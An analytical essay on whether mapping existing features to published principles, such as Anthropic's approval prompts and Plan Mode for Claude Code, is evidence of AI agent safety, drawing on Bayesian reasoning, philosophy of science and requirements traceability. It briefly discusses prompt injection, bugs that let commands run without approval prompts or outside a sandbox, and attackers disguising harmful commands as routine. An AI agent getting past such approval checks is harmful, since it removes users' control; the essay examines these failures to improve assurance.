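# Can mapping existing features to principles count as evidence that an AI system is safe?

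## What is a post hoc mapping, and what would it be evidence for?

Companies that build AI systems often publish a short list of principles, such as transparency or human control, and pair each one with something they already do. A principle is a general statement of what a system or its developer should achieve or respect. A feature is a concrete design choice, safeguard or practice in the product or the organisation. A post hoc mapping is a claim, made after a feature exists, that the feature meets a principle. The question is whether such a claim gives an outsider any good reason to think the system is safe.

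Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a small example in August 2025. Its policy post *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* lists five principles for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools. Agents should leave humans in control, act transparently, fit human values and expectations, protect privacy, and resist attack. Many of the post's examples come from Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and runs code on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code may read the files in the folder where the user starts it, but it must ask before it changes code or systems. Anthropic cites these approval prompts as an example of human control.

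In April 2026 came a follow-up, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, with more examples. One is Plan Mode, in which Claude shows the user its whole plan and waits for approval before doing anything. Five of the pairs from the two posts look like this:

| Principle | Feature | The link, as Anthropic explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control | Approval prompts (2025 post) | People should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, above all before high-stakes decisions |
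| Keep humans in control | Plan Mode (2026 post) | One review of the whole plan replaces dozens of prompts that users may tune out |
| Be transparent | Live to-do checklist (2025 post) | Users see what Claude intends to do and can question or change it |
| Protect privacy | Controls on "connectors", the outside services Claude can reach (2025 post) | Users and administrators decide which tools and information Claude can get at |
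| Secure the agent's interactions | Classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions aimed at the agent (2025 post) | Attackers may trick an agent into leaking data or dropping its original task |

In 2025, Anthropic matched no feature to the principle about human values. It wrote that reliable measures of an agent's values are hard to build, and that control and transparency would matter all the more until such measures exist. By 2026 the company had a training method to match to the principle. It trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause and ask.

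Anthropic offers all this as illustration. It called the 2025 post an "early framework" and wrote that it aims to adhere to the principles. In the 2026 post, it conceded that its defences against prompt injection do not guarantee protection, and that companies test their agents by their own methods without independent verification. Anthropic does not present either post as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, so it would be unfair to judge them as failed safety cases. It is still worth working out what readers may infer from the posts, because a list of principles with a working feature beside nearly every one is easy to mistake for proof of safety.

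### When the features appeared

Claude Code was released as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, the date of Willison's (2025) blog entry *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. In its announcement, which has the same title, Anthropic already promised "keeping you in the loop at every step", about six months before the framework.

Most of the other dates come from the product's release notes, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). The to-do list arrived on 30 April 2025. From 13 May, users could redirect Claude by sending it messages mid-task. Plan Mode existed by 24 June, when Anthropic shipped improvements to it. Connector settings appear in entries dated 2 April, but the true dates are probably earlier. Seventeen versions share that date, which looks like a bulk upload. The injection classifiers have no entry of their own, though Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that Claude "already" used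 them.

Every feature in the table is older than the framework, including Plan Mode. Anthropic left Plan Mode out of the 2025 post and then described it as new in 2026, when it was at least nine months old.

Even if a mapping appears after a feature, the principle may have shaped the feature's design, because a company can work by a principle for years before publishing it. To find out whether it did, one has to know how the feature was developed.

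### Three meanings of "post hoc"

People use "post hoc" for at least three different histories, and they are not equally damaging.

Sometimes a feature is built for another reason and linked to a principle only later. Plan Mode is a fair example. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described its origin in The Light Cone podcast episode *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. Users kept asking Claude to think up a plan but write no code yet. Cherny read those requests on a Sunday night, wrote the feature in about thirty minutes, and released it on Monday morning. By his account, it only added a sentence to the prompt telling Claude not to code. The 2026 post instead presents Plan Mode as a response to repeated approval prompts wearing users out. Both explanations could be true, and users who want to see a plan before any code do want a say in the work, which is close to human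 control. But Cherny's account doesn't mention prompt fatigue.

This seems to have been the team's normal way of working. In an earlier interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, Cherny said there had been no master plan, and the product manager Cat Wu said very little of the roadmap came from the top. Team members mostly built what they wished the product had. User demand also shaped the product, and it can loosen human control as easily as tighten it. For example, the team added an auto-accept setting, which lets Claude edit files without asking, because many users had come to trust it and didn't want to be interrupted.

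In other cases the reasoning came first and the company wrote it down later. The approval prompts seem to be one of these cases. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny traces them to the first internal version, in September 2024. Anthropic's safety teams objected to letting a model run commands on a computer unchecked, and nobody was sure the problem had a solution. Cherny and Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, settled on having the system ask the human when it is unsure. A safety concern therefore shaped the design eleven months before the framework appeared. The evidence for this is Cherny's memory some eighteen months later, which is weaker than a design document from the time, although it fits well with the promise in the launch announcement.

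The to-do list is harder to classify. At release, Anthropic said it helps Claude "stay on track and be more organized", which is a benefit to the model's work. By August, Anthropic was citing it as an example of transparency towards users. But one line in a release note is weak evidence of what the team intended. The host of the Pragmatic Engineer interview recalls Cherny showing 15 or 20 working prototypes of the list, and making that many suggests concern for what users see.

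A mapping is weakest as evidence when the company chose or worded its principles with its features already in view. The philosopher Luciano Floridi named this "digital ethics shopping". *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) quotes his definition of it as the malpractice of mixing and matching principles to "retrofit some pre-existing behaviours" and justify them afterwards. If a company chose its principles this way, the features were bound to match them, so the match provides no information about the product.

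There is little sign that Anthropic chose its principles to flatter its product. It included one for which it had no feature to show, and explained why that one is hard to measure. Transparency and privacy are also conventional choices; a review that Morley and colleagues cite found each of them in more than half of 84 documents on AI ethics. There is more sign of it in the wording. The control principle, headed in full "Keeping humans in control while enabling agent autonomy", is so broad that it is hard to think of a permission system that would not fit. Under it Anthropic lists both the approval prompt and the user's power to switch the prompt off for routine tasks.

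### Why nobody can check a principle as it stands

People have complained about this looseness for years. According to Morley and colleagues, by 2019 companies, governments and academics had produced more than 70 documents recommending principles for AI in about three years. The documents shared broad themes, but Morley and colleagues called the agreement fragile because the terms varied and no law stopped a country or company from switching to a more convenient set. Developers found such abstract principles of little use in their daily work. In one survey from the period, 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for handling ethical questions.

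Two years later, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, put the number of principles and guidelines at nearly a hundred and examined how engineers might apply them. Some translate well into practice. Reliability has established measures, and contestability, the principle that people can challenge what a system decides about them, becomes a requirement for a function or process that lets them do so. For other principles, engineers can only compare their work with accepted good practice. Zhu and colleagues also describe a difficulty specific to AI. Nobody can list in advance every goal and side effect that matters for a system that acts on its own, so developers also have to keep checking it after release.

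A successful translation produces a requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to check. "Keep humans in control" is too imprecise to be a requirement, but "Claude Code must wait for the user's answer before it runs any command that changes a file" is one. A tester could spend an afternoon trying to make Claude Code violate it.

The release notes show why the difference matters. In May 2025 Anthropic fixed a bug that sometimes kept the permission prompt for outside tools from displaying correctly. In April 2026 it fixed another, which let some commands run outside their protective sandbox with no prompt. A command that changes a file without a prompt clearly violates a requirement like the one above. It is hard to say whether it violates the principle, and the mapping from prompts to human control reads the same before and after the fix. Deliberate changes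 raise the same problem. In June 2025 Anthropic cut the number of prompts it considered unnecessary, and in April 2026 it added a command that scans a user's past sessions and proposes a list of common read-only actions to allow without a prompt. Each change sounds sensible, but the principle doesn't specify how many more the company could make before humans were no longer in control.

Engineers who work from requirements usually keep a record linking each requirement to the design, code and tests that address it, a practice called traceability. A table of principles and features looks similar, but it has principles in place of requirements.

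### What a mapping can be used for

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the mapping is for.

The most modest use of a post hoc mapping is to explain a principle. "Human control" could mean a legal right, an off switch or a seat on a committee, and readers can see from the approval prompt what Anthropic means by it. For this purpose, the feature only has to exist and be a good example, and it hardly matters whether the feature or the principle came first. Anthropic's posts explain their principles well. Zhu and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's estimate of how a system will behave, from trustworthiness, how it actually performs. The risk is that a clear example can raise readers' trust without giving them any information about the system's trustworthiness.

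A mapping can also show that a product complies with a text, such as a contract, a standard or a customer's security policy. Suppose a bank allows coding agents only if they ask before altering files. Pointing to Claude Code's approval prompt, along with a test that it works, shows that it meets the rule. The value of showing compliance depends on the text. If the bank's rule were merely that humans must stay in control, almost any dialogue box would satisfy it. A product can also meet a precise rule without making anyone safer, if the rule requires the wrong thing.

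The more ambitious use of a mapping is to support a claim of safety, for instance that approval prompts make it unlikely that Claude Code will do serious damage its user did not want. The mapping becomes assurance evidence only in this use, meaning information that gives an outsider good reason to be more confident in a specific claim about a system. The existence of the feature does very little to support such a claim, because the prompt has to appear before the dangerous action and show enough for the user to recognise the danger, and the user has to read it and say no. A mapping is evidence for the first of these conditions at most. Anthropic itself reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and a controlled study in 2026 measured the prompts' effect.

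A safety claim must also specify what kind of safety it is about, while an explanation can leave this open. Another post, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, presents the same read-only default and prompts as the company's approach to keeping users secure. One feature can reasonably illustrate two ideas, but "the user can steer the agent" and "an attacker cannot get a harmful command past the user" are separate claims. If an attacker learned to make a harmful command look routine, the prompts could support the first claim but not the second.

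The closest thing to assurance evidence in the two posts is a measurement related to the principle that initially had no feature. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often. The company takes this as a sign of what training Claude to pause has achieved. The measurement is stronger evidence than pairing a principle with a feature, because the result could have been different. But it doesn't show that the training worked, because Anthropic gives no comparison with a model that didn't have the training, and a count of pauses doesn't show whether Claude stopped when its user would have wanted to be asked.

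## Does it matter that the mapping was made afterwards?

A measurement can come out badly for the company that takes it. A mapping written with the finished product in view hardly can, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what this costs the mapping as evidence. In terms of odds, the theorem reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{met}\mid\text{mapping})}{P(\text{not met}\mid\text{mapping})}=\frac{P(\text{met})}{P(\text{not met})}\times\frac{P(\text{mapping}\mid\text{met})}{P(\text{mapping}\mid\text{not met})}$$

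Here "met" means that the product meets the principle. The posterior odds, on the left, are the odds a reader should hold after seeing the mapping. They equal the prior odds, which the reader held before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the mapping if the product meets the principle, divided by its probability if the product doesn't. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reader's odds should stay the same.

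A company that meets its principle can nearly always write a mapping, but a company that doesn't can usually write one too, so a mapping is weak evidence that the principle is met. Suppose an agent's approval prompts show so little information that users approve everything. Its maker can still list "approval prompts" beside "human control", and that row of the mapping will look the same as it would for an agent with excellent prompts.

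The formula doesn't include the date of the mapping, but writing it afterwards still matters because it tends to raise the denominator of the ratio. The writer can choose from every existing feature and can sometimes still adjust the wording of the principle.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a product has 12 features and its maker has 5 principles. Suppose a competent writer has a 0.3 chance of plausibly tying any given feature to any given principle, even one the product doesn't meet. These numbers are invented.

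The chance that none of the 12 features fits a given principle is 0.7^12, or about 0.014, so the writer finds at least one feature for it with probability 0.986. If the principles are independent, the writer fills all five rows with probability 0.986^5, or about 0.93. A company that meets all five principles fills them with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of a full table is at most 1/0.93, or about 1.07. A reader who was 50% confident that the company meets all five principles should end at 52% or below.

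By contrast, if 90% of compliant systems and 10% of non-compliant systems pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the same reader's confidence that the system is compliant from 50% to 90%. The calculation is the same even if someone runs the test years after the designers finished.

The result for the table depends heavily on how loosely the writer matches features to principles. If the chance of a plausible tie is 0.1, a non-compliant company fills the table only 19% of the time, and a full table could raise the reader's confidence that the company complied to as much as 84%. But a mature coding agent has many features, and with 40 of them a non-compliant company would fill the table 93% of the time even at that stricter standard. The calculation also assumes that each attempt to match a feature to a principle succeeds or fails independently. If one principle is so demanding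 that hardly any feature fits it, the attempts to fill that row will tend to fail together, and full tables will be rarer than the calculation suggests.

The calculation also assumes that the reader already knows the features. Someone who first hears of Claude Code's approval prompts from Anthropic's table learns something about safety, because an agent that asks before acting is probably easier to control than one that never asks. But they could have learned the same thing from the release notes, so pairing the feature with a principle adds little.

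An empty row can be much more informative than a full table. Suppose a company that meets all five principles leaves a gap in the table 1% of the time, and a company that doesn't meet them all leaves one about 7% of the time. A gap would then lower a 50% belief that the company meets the principles to about 13%, while a full table would raise it by less than two percentage points.

An admitted gap is also good evidence that the writer is strict. With a 0.3 chance of a tie, a writer leaves the row for an unmet principle empty 1.4% of the time, while a strict writer, who would accept only 2% of arbitrary features, leaves it empty 78% of the time. A strict writer's other rows therefore deserve more weight. This writer would fill the row for an unmet principle only 22% of the time, so each filled row has a likelihood ratio of up to 4.6.

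Anthropic's 2025 post matched no feature to the principle about human values. This gap is a reason to doubt that the company could then show it met that principle, but also a modest reason to take its matches for the other four principles more seriously. The reason is only modest because a company that expects readers to reason this way could leave a gap on purpose, and because even someone matching features loosely might have found none for human values.

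### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries over whether facts that a theory predicts support it more than facts it accommodates. A theory accommodates a fact if someone designed the theory to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if the theory fits it without having been designed to. Mapping raises a very similar problem, in which the theory is that the product meets the principle and the facts are the product's features.

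The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell, who held that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason for it, and the extra support comes from that reason, so a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data are known.

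Colin Howson gives an example in which data strongly support a hypothesis that was based on them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and counts how many are black. They then propose that the urn contains about the same proportion of black tickets.

On this view, the date of Anthropic's framework is irrelevant in itself, and a reader should look for the other reasons. For the approval prompts, one is Boris Cherny's account that they addressed an objection from Anthropic's safety teams in 2024, well before anyone published the principle. His account suggests that people at Anthropic designed the prompts for control, but it is weaker evidence that the prompts provide it.

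Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, agrees that time order is irrelevant. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but the drift still supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Worrall objects to ad hoc fits, such as a creationist's claim that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-shaped patterns already in the rocks. This version of creationism fits the fossil record perfectly, so the fossils give someone who is already a creationist an excellent reason to adopt it, but they give no one a reason to become a creationist.

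Worrall applies the same standard to respectable science. A nineteenth-century physicist could calculate the wavelength of sodium light by measuring the light and dark fringes it makes. The fringes support that value if the wave theory of light is true, but they don't support the wave theory itself. The physicist is better off than the creationist only because there was independent evidence for the wave theory.

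The most useful way to read a mapping may be as support for a conditional claim. Anthropic's table gives good support to the claim that if Claude Code keeps humans in control, approval prompts are a large part of how it does so. But the row on approval prompts gives no evidence that Claude Code does keep humans in control.

Worrall describes two ways a fact can support the general theory as well. In the first, someone fits the theory to some data, and it then correctly predicts something else. For approval prompts, such a prediction might be that users will refuse a harmful command when an experimenter slips one in. In the second, the fact follows naturally from the theory's central idea. Mars, for example, sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's theory explains this without special adjustment, because the Earth periodically overtakes Mars, whereas Ptolemy's needs an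 extra circle added to the planet's orbit. Approval prompts do fairly well by this standard, since anyone who set out to keep humans in control of an agent would probably think of having it ask before acting. The to-do list does worse, because it makes Claude transparent only if users read it and it matches what Claude does.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point in a noisy data set and still predict the next point badly. One remedy is the Akaike criterion, which scores a model by its fit (the logarithm of the probability it gives the data) minus its number of adjustable parameters.

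Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If a reader can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, it doesn't matter that only Penny made predictions. Otherwise, Penny's successful predictions are evidence that she didn't overfit.

Whoever makes a mapping can adjust the wording of the principle, the choice of feature, and how much a feature must do to count as meeting the principle. When the mapping was written doesn't matter to readers who can examine the link between feature and principle in detail, but those who see only the finished table have reason to prefer a company that published its table first. A mapping can be tested against the next release, much as a model can be tested against new data. Anthropic's control principle does poorly on this test because it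 covers both the permission prompts and the switch that turns them off, so it is little help in predicting what the next version of the permission system will look like.

Patrick Maher's coin example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what a record of successful prediction could add. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and says the next will be heads. Another predicts all 99 correctly in advance and also says the next will be heads. Most people trust the second person's prediction more, because 99 correct guesses suggest a reliable method. A company that repeatedly announced what its principles required, and then built it, would give readers a similar reason to trust its next feature, but a table written after the features were built does not.

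In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and would be very unlikely to fit it so well if it were false. She gives the example of a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and found one. When the police had its driver back into her car again, the fin fit the dent perfectly. The fin also had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent to find the suspect and then used it as evidence against him, which was legitimate because the wrong car would have been very unlikely to match so well.

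Immanuel Velikovsky is at the opposite extreme. He believed that a near miss by a huge comet caused the catastrophes of the Old Testament. When a culture's records mentioned no catastrophe, he concluded that the culture had suffered collective amnesia. He would have concluded this whether or not the culture had forgotten anything.

Mayo warns against confusing a procedure that is bound to produce some fitting claim with one that would do so even if that claim were false. Bathroom scales always produce a weight that fits the reading, but good scales rarely produce a false one. A mapping is therefore open to objection if its author went through a feature list until something fit, because that author would have written much the same thing about a product that failed the principle. Being bound to write something is not itself an objection. If the author had listed a feature only after outside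 testers had tried hard to defeat it and failed, the mapping could be strong evidence even though it was made afterwards.

Severity also limits which claims a good test supports. Passing a test of whether prompts appear before every file change is strong evidence that they appear, but hardly any evidence that users understand them. Mayo's account needs no prior probabilities, so readers who dislike the 50% starting point in the invented example can still reach the same verdict on the full table.

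Accommodation may also have an advantage over prediction. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) points out that a scientist who has made a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data to fit it, whereas nobody could have faked data for the sake of a hypothesis that came later. Similarly, a feature built to satisfy a published principle might be hollow, added only to fill a row in a table. Plan Mode can't be that kind of feature, because Cherny wrote it in response to repeated requests from users.

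This counts in favour of older features, but it isn't enough to make the mapping evidence of safety. Dellsén's argument covers only data that would support the hypothesis if they were accurate. Being more confident that Plan Mode is genuine helps only to the extent that a genuine Plan Mode is evidence of human control, and the mapping doesn't show whether it is.

### Hypothesising after the results are known

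Scientists use the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", for presenting an accommodation as a prediction. A researcher finds a pattern in the data, thinks of a hypothesis to explain it, and reports the hypothesis as if it had come first. *HARKing, transparency, and honesty in reporting* (Reito, Christensen and Overgaard, 2026) describes this as a recurring problem in clinical research that makes evidence look stronger than it is. It needn't be dishonest, because hindsight can convince researchers that they expected the result.

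A mapping made afterwards is weaker evidence the more widely the researcher searched. Mayo notes that someone who checks 20 unrelated factors will find at least one "significant" result by chance more than half the time. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* recommends judging a pattern against the size and breadth of the search that found it. Readers of a mapping almost never know how large or broad that search was. The invented company above could search 60 pairs of feature and principle, and its readers would see only the pairs that matched.

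Anthropic did not hide the order of events, since anyone can compare its release notes with the date of the framework. The closest thing in its posts to HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) is the prompt-fatigue explanation of Plan Mode, though that explanation may be true.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, measurements and analysis plan before they run the study. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* explains that this leaves much less room to adjust the theory or the statistical tests to suit the outcome. Before measuring anything, a company could preregister a mapping by fixing the wording of the principle, naming the feature, and stating which result would count as failure.

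Preregistration has a mixed record. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 preregistered psychology papers, which found that researchers often departed from their plans. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that once scientists can earn a badge for registering a plan, some will write the plan after seeing the results. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that preregistration can help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in Karl Popper's, and that it doesn't help at all if researchers may deviate from the plan.

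Announcing a vague plan early doesn't make it better evidence. A company could announce in January that it will build features to keep humans in control, and announce in December that it has done so. That would meet the rule about timing, but a reader in December would know about as much as if the company had written both statements that week.

### A defence of writing it up afterwards

Software engineers have a well-known argument for tidying up the record. *A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that nobody designs software by deriving it from requirements step by step. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Important details emerge only during the work, and some force designers to backtrack. People make mistakes, bring favourite ideas with them, and reuse code written for something else. The paper still recommends that designers "fake" a rational process by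 producing the documents they would have produced if they had worked in the ideal order.

They compare this to mathematics. The first proof of a theorem is often convoluted, and mathematicians publish a cleaner one because readers care much more about whether the theorem is true than how someone found it. Likewise, people read software documents to understand the program.

Parnas and Clements set strict standards for the documents, which limits how far their argument supports post hoc mappings. Every statement in the requirements must hold for all acceptable products, so none may depend on how the designers built this one. A principle worded to suit an existing permission system would break that rule. The documents must also mark any missing information. Designers try to write the documents in the ideal order and use them as they work, and a decision doesn't count as made until it is in the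 documents. Parnas and Clements are scathing about documentation that programmers write as an afterthought. By that stage the writers know the system so well that they record small details and leave out the big decisions, which seem obvious to them.

They depart from the ideal in one way, by recording every design alternative they considered and rejected, along with their reasons for both, so that a maintainer can look up a decision years later. For Claude Code's approval prompts, such a record might explain why the team didn't also require approval for reading files, or confine the agent to a sandbox from the start. It would also show an outside assessor which other designs were available, and the assessor could check whether the reasons for rejecting them were good.

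In an earlier version of the essay, from 1985, Parnas and Clements also discuss decisions that have no deep rationale. They write that when designers keep a constant in an equation only because it works, the document should say so and not mislead later readers into imagining a better reason. Cherny's account of Plan Mode would be a good entry by this standard.

The defence clearly covers explanation and maintenance. Parnas and Clements support it with the requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose tests, and maintainers used it to work out what they could change. This is one case, reported by people close to the project, but it is the right sort of evidence for a claim about usefulness.

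The comparison with mathematics does less to support a mapping as evidence of safety than it seems to. A polished proof convinces readers because they can check every step, so its history doesn't matter. Some of the documents in the essay can partly be checked in this way, because the design document for each part of the program includes an argument that code with the stated properties would meet the specification. But a row that pairs "approval prompts" with "human control" has no steps to check. Even the best design document shows only what the program should do. Parnas and Clements leave testing and review out of their idealised process, but they say they do both extensively whenever they apply it.

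When a change invalidates a document, Parnas and Clements want the designers to rewrite it as if the change had been the original design. This helps maintainers, who then have only one consistent account to read, but a safety assessor may lose the most important fact in the file. Suppose Claude Code had to ask before every file change, a tester found commands that changed files without asking, and someone then narrowed the requirement to exclude those commands. The rewritten document would show the product fully meeting its requirement, and the assessor might not learn that the requirement had been narrowed. In the 1985 version of the essay, Parnas and Clements guard against this by asking designers to list decisions from earlier versions of a document among the rejected alternatives.

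## How does requirements traceability differ from a mapping to principles?

An assessor can notice that a company has narrowed a requirement only if someone recorded which design, code and tests were based on the old wording. Standards for safety-critical software usually require this kind of traceability. The record consists of trace links, each connecting two development items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it.

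### From a hazard to a test

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) takes an example from DroneResponse, a system that uses groups of drones in emergencies such as search and rescue. American regulators close some airspace to drones, and a drone that strayed into it could cause an accident involving a passenger flight or a medical evacuation.

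The chain of links begins with that hazard. Safety analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to the events that could cause it. One basic fault in this tree is that the drone relies on out-of-date airspace data. Developers write a requirement to prevent the fault, then a design, code and a test, and link the items to one another.

| Item | In the drone system |
|---|---|
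| Hazard | A drone flies into restricted airspace |
| Fault | The drone relies on out-of-date airspace data |
| Requirement | In autonomous mode, the drone must fetch restricted-airspace data from LAANC, an American airspace-data system |
| Design | The drone fetches the data whenever it plans a new flight path |
| Code | A file called OnDemandAirspace.java |
| Test | An acceptance test of whether the drone steers itself into restricted airspace |

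A full traceability chain ends with the test result. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, also mandates links from requirements to "non-conformances", so a recorded failure stays linked to the requirement the software did not meet.

Anthropic's row on approval prompts connects a principle to a feature but leaves out most of this chain. It doesn't list a specific accident, a fault that could lead to it, a requirement or a test, and it has no place to record that the prompts once failed to appear.

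### Tracing in both directions

NASA's rule requires links that engineers can follow in both directions. If a requirement leads to no design, code or test, nobody has built or checked it. Code that traces back to no requirement is extra functionality, which adds complexity and more places for problems to occur. NASA calls an item with no source an "orphan".

Teams can keep an orphan, meaning a feature with no parent requirement. The developers and assurance staff discuss whether the feature is necessary, and if they decide it is, they add the missing requirement. Ordinary traceability therefore allows post hoc links, as a mapping to principles does. But the team first has to notice that the requirement is missing and defend keeping the feature, and NASA warns teams against "gold plating", meaning unnecessary functionality. The new requirement then needs its own test, whereas a principle does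 not.

A company that starts from its features and looks for matching principles won't discover missing requirements or orphans, which are features that no requirement calls for. Suppose nobody at Anthropic had thought to require that each approval prompt show enough detail for the user to recognise a dangerous command. A list of features wouldn't reveal that the requirement was missing. It wouldn't expose orphans either, because the company can leave off any feature that has no matching principle. One possible orphan is the command that Anthropic added in April 2026 to suggest read-only actions that Claude may take without a prompt. Under two-way tracing, Anthropic would have to say which requirement calls for that command and check that it doesn't conflict with any requirement to ask first.

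A table organised by principle is somewhat better because an empty row shows that a principle has no matching feature, as happened in Anthropic's framework in 2025. But a single feature is enough to fill a row, even if the principle requires much more. If engineers broke "keep humans in control" down into requirements, they might need dozens, and the approval prompts would meet only a few.

Developers also have to keep looking for gaps as the product changes. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes a way to make each requirement an element of the program's code. A tool can then list, for any version, the requirements that no production code refers to and those that no test refers to. Teams in regulated industries typically spend weeks collecting this information before an audit. The method would suit a product like Claude Code, which changes often, but it only checks that references exist, and a test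 can refer to a requirement without checking anything important.

Optional features complicate the links further. *PLACIDUS* (2024) models a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, with six optional features and 36 valid combinations. One option lets the pump monitor how fast it is delivering a drug. A requirement that depends on this monitoring might hold for some pumps and fail for others, so the model records which versions include which parts. Similarly, if Claude Code users turn on auto-accept for file edits, an argument that relies on approval prompts for those edits no longer applies. A mapping row that says only "approval prompts" doesn't distinguish between the two settings.

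### Why a link is not a proof

The drones in the example used to fetch airspace data continuously. The developers replaced this with the less demanding check in the table, which runs only when a drone plans a new path. The chain was complete both before and after the change. But if regulators closed an area halfway through a flight, a drone with the new design might rely on out-of-date data, which is the fault the requirement was meant to prevent.

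Agrawal and Cleland-Huang say that a safety analyst has to decide whether the new design is less safe. Their tool is meant to help by highlighting the replaced design and code, sending warnings to the linked parts of the safety analysis, and asking the developer for reasons and alternatives. They illustrate the idea on this one system and don't measure whether analysts catch more problems with the tool.

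Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two specialists in software requirements, stated what must be true before a set of linked items is enough. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) gives their condition as:

$$S, K \vdash R$$

Here R is the requirement, S is the system's specification, and K is domain knowledge, meaning facts and assumptions about the world the system operates in. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from S and K together.

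For approval prompts, R might be that Claude Code never deletes work its user wanted to keep. S might be that Claude Code waits for the user's answer before it runs any command that changes a file, and obeys a refusal. R doesn't follow from S alone, because a user could approve a command that deletes work they wanted to keep. The argument also needs an assumption in K, such as that users read every prompt, recognise any command that would delete work they want, and refuse it.

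With that assumption, R is easy to derive, but it would be just as easy to derive for a bad prompt, since anyone can reach R by assuming enough. The condition is useful because it requires the author to write the assumption down, so that other people can doubt it or test it. Anthropic's own report that users stop paying attention to repeated prompts is a reason to doubt this assumption.

Assumptions can also stop being true. *Advanced Traceability*, a chapter from the textbook *Requirements Engineering* by Hull, Jackson and Dick, describes a series of accidents on the New York subway in the 1970s. The signalling software depended on an assumption about trains' stopping distance. This was correct at first, but trains grew heavier and needed more distance to stop, so the unchanged software no longer met its requirements. The assumption that a programmer reads every approval prompt could fail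 in a similar way if the number of prompts rose from five a day to fifty.

### Writing the argument down

Hull, Jackson and Dick recommend attaching a satisfaction argument to the links, an approach they call "rich traceability". A satisfaction argument shows why the linked design items, given stated assumptions, are enough to meet a requirement. In their example, a military vehicle must be able to cross a type of terrain called 4A. Ordinary links connect this requirement to properties of the vehicle, including power to all its wheels, 25 cm of ground clearance and a weight of at most 1.5 tonnes. A non-expert can't tell from the links why the limit is 1.5 tonnes, or whether these properties are enough.

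The satisfaction argument adds the domain knowledge that terrain 4A can support half a tonne per axle and the design requirement that the vehicle have three axles. The reader can now see that the 1.5-tonne limit comes from multiplying these two numbers, and that if a designer removed an axle to save money, the limit would fall to one tonne even though every link in the original set would still be there.

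The argument also records how the items combine. All of the vehicle's properties are necessary, so "and" joins them. In another of the chapter's examples, a cooker must boil 10 litres of water in 4 minutes, and the argument uses "or" because the cooker can have either a 3 kW electric plate or a gas ring with gas at sufficient pressure.

The electric plate would not work. Heating 10 litres of water from 20°C to 100°C takes about 3.4 megajoules, so doing it in 4 minutes requires about 14 kW, and the plate supplies only 3 kW. The numbers were probably only there to illustrate the notation, but the mistake shows the method's value. Because the argument is written down, a reader can check the arithmetic and find the flaw. The row that pairs approval prompts with human control contains no similar claim that a reader could check by calculation.

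Satisfaction arguments take a lot of work. A project to modernise a main railway line in Britain had about 500 of them, which two to five engineers maintained for about three years. At 220 working days a year, that is roughly three to seven engineer-days per argument. The chapter describes this effort as "amply repaid" by the extra confidence the arguments gave. This is the opinion of people who advocate the method, and a sponsor's confidence doesn't measure how safe the railway became.

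Language models might reduce the work involved. *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (2023) notes that very little research had gone into judging whether linked items fully satisfy a requirement, which is harder than finding items to link. Its automated check tests whether the design text covers the main concepts in the requirement. A check of this kind could catch a forgotten topic, but it might well pass the cooker, whose design is about cooking but has too little power. If a model can write a fluent argument for any pair of principle and feature, the existence of an argument is very weak evidence, and readers have to check its steps.

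### Letting a proof choose the links

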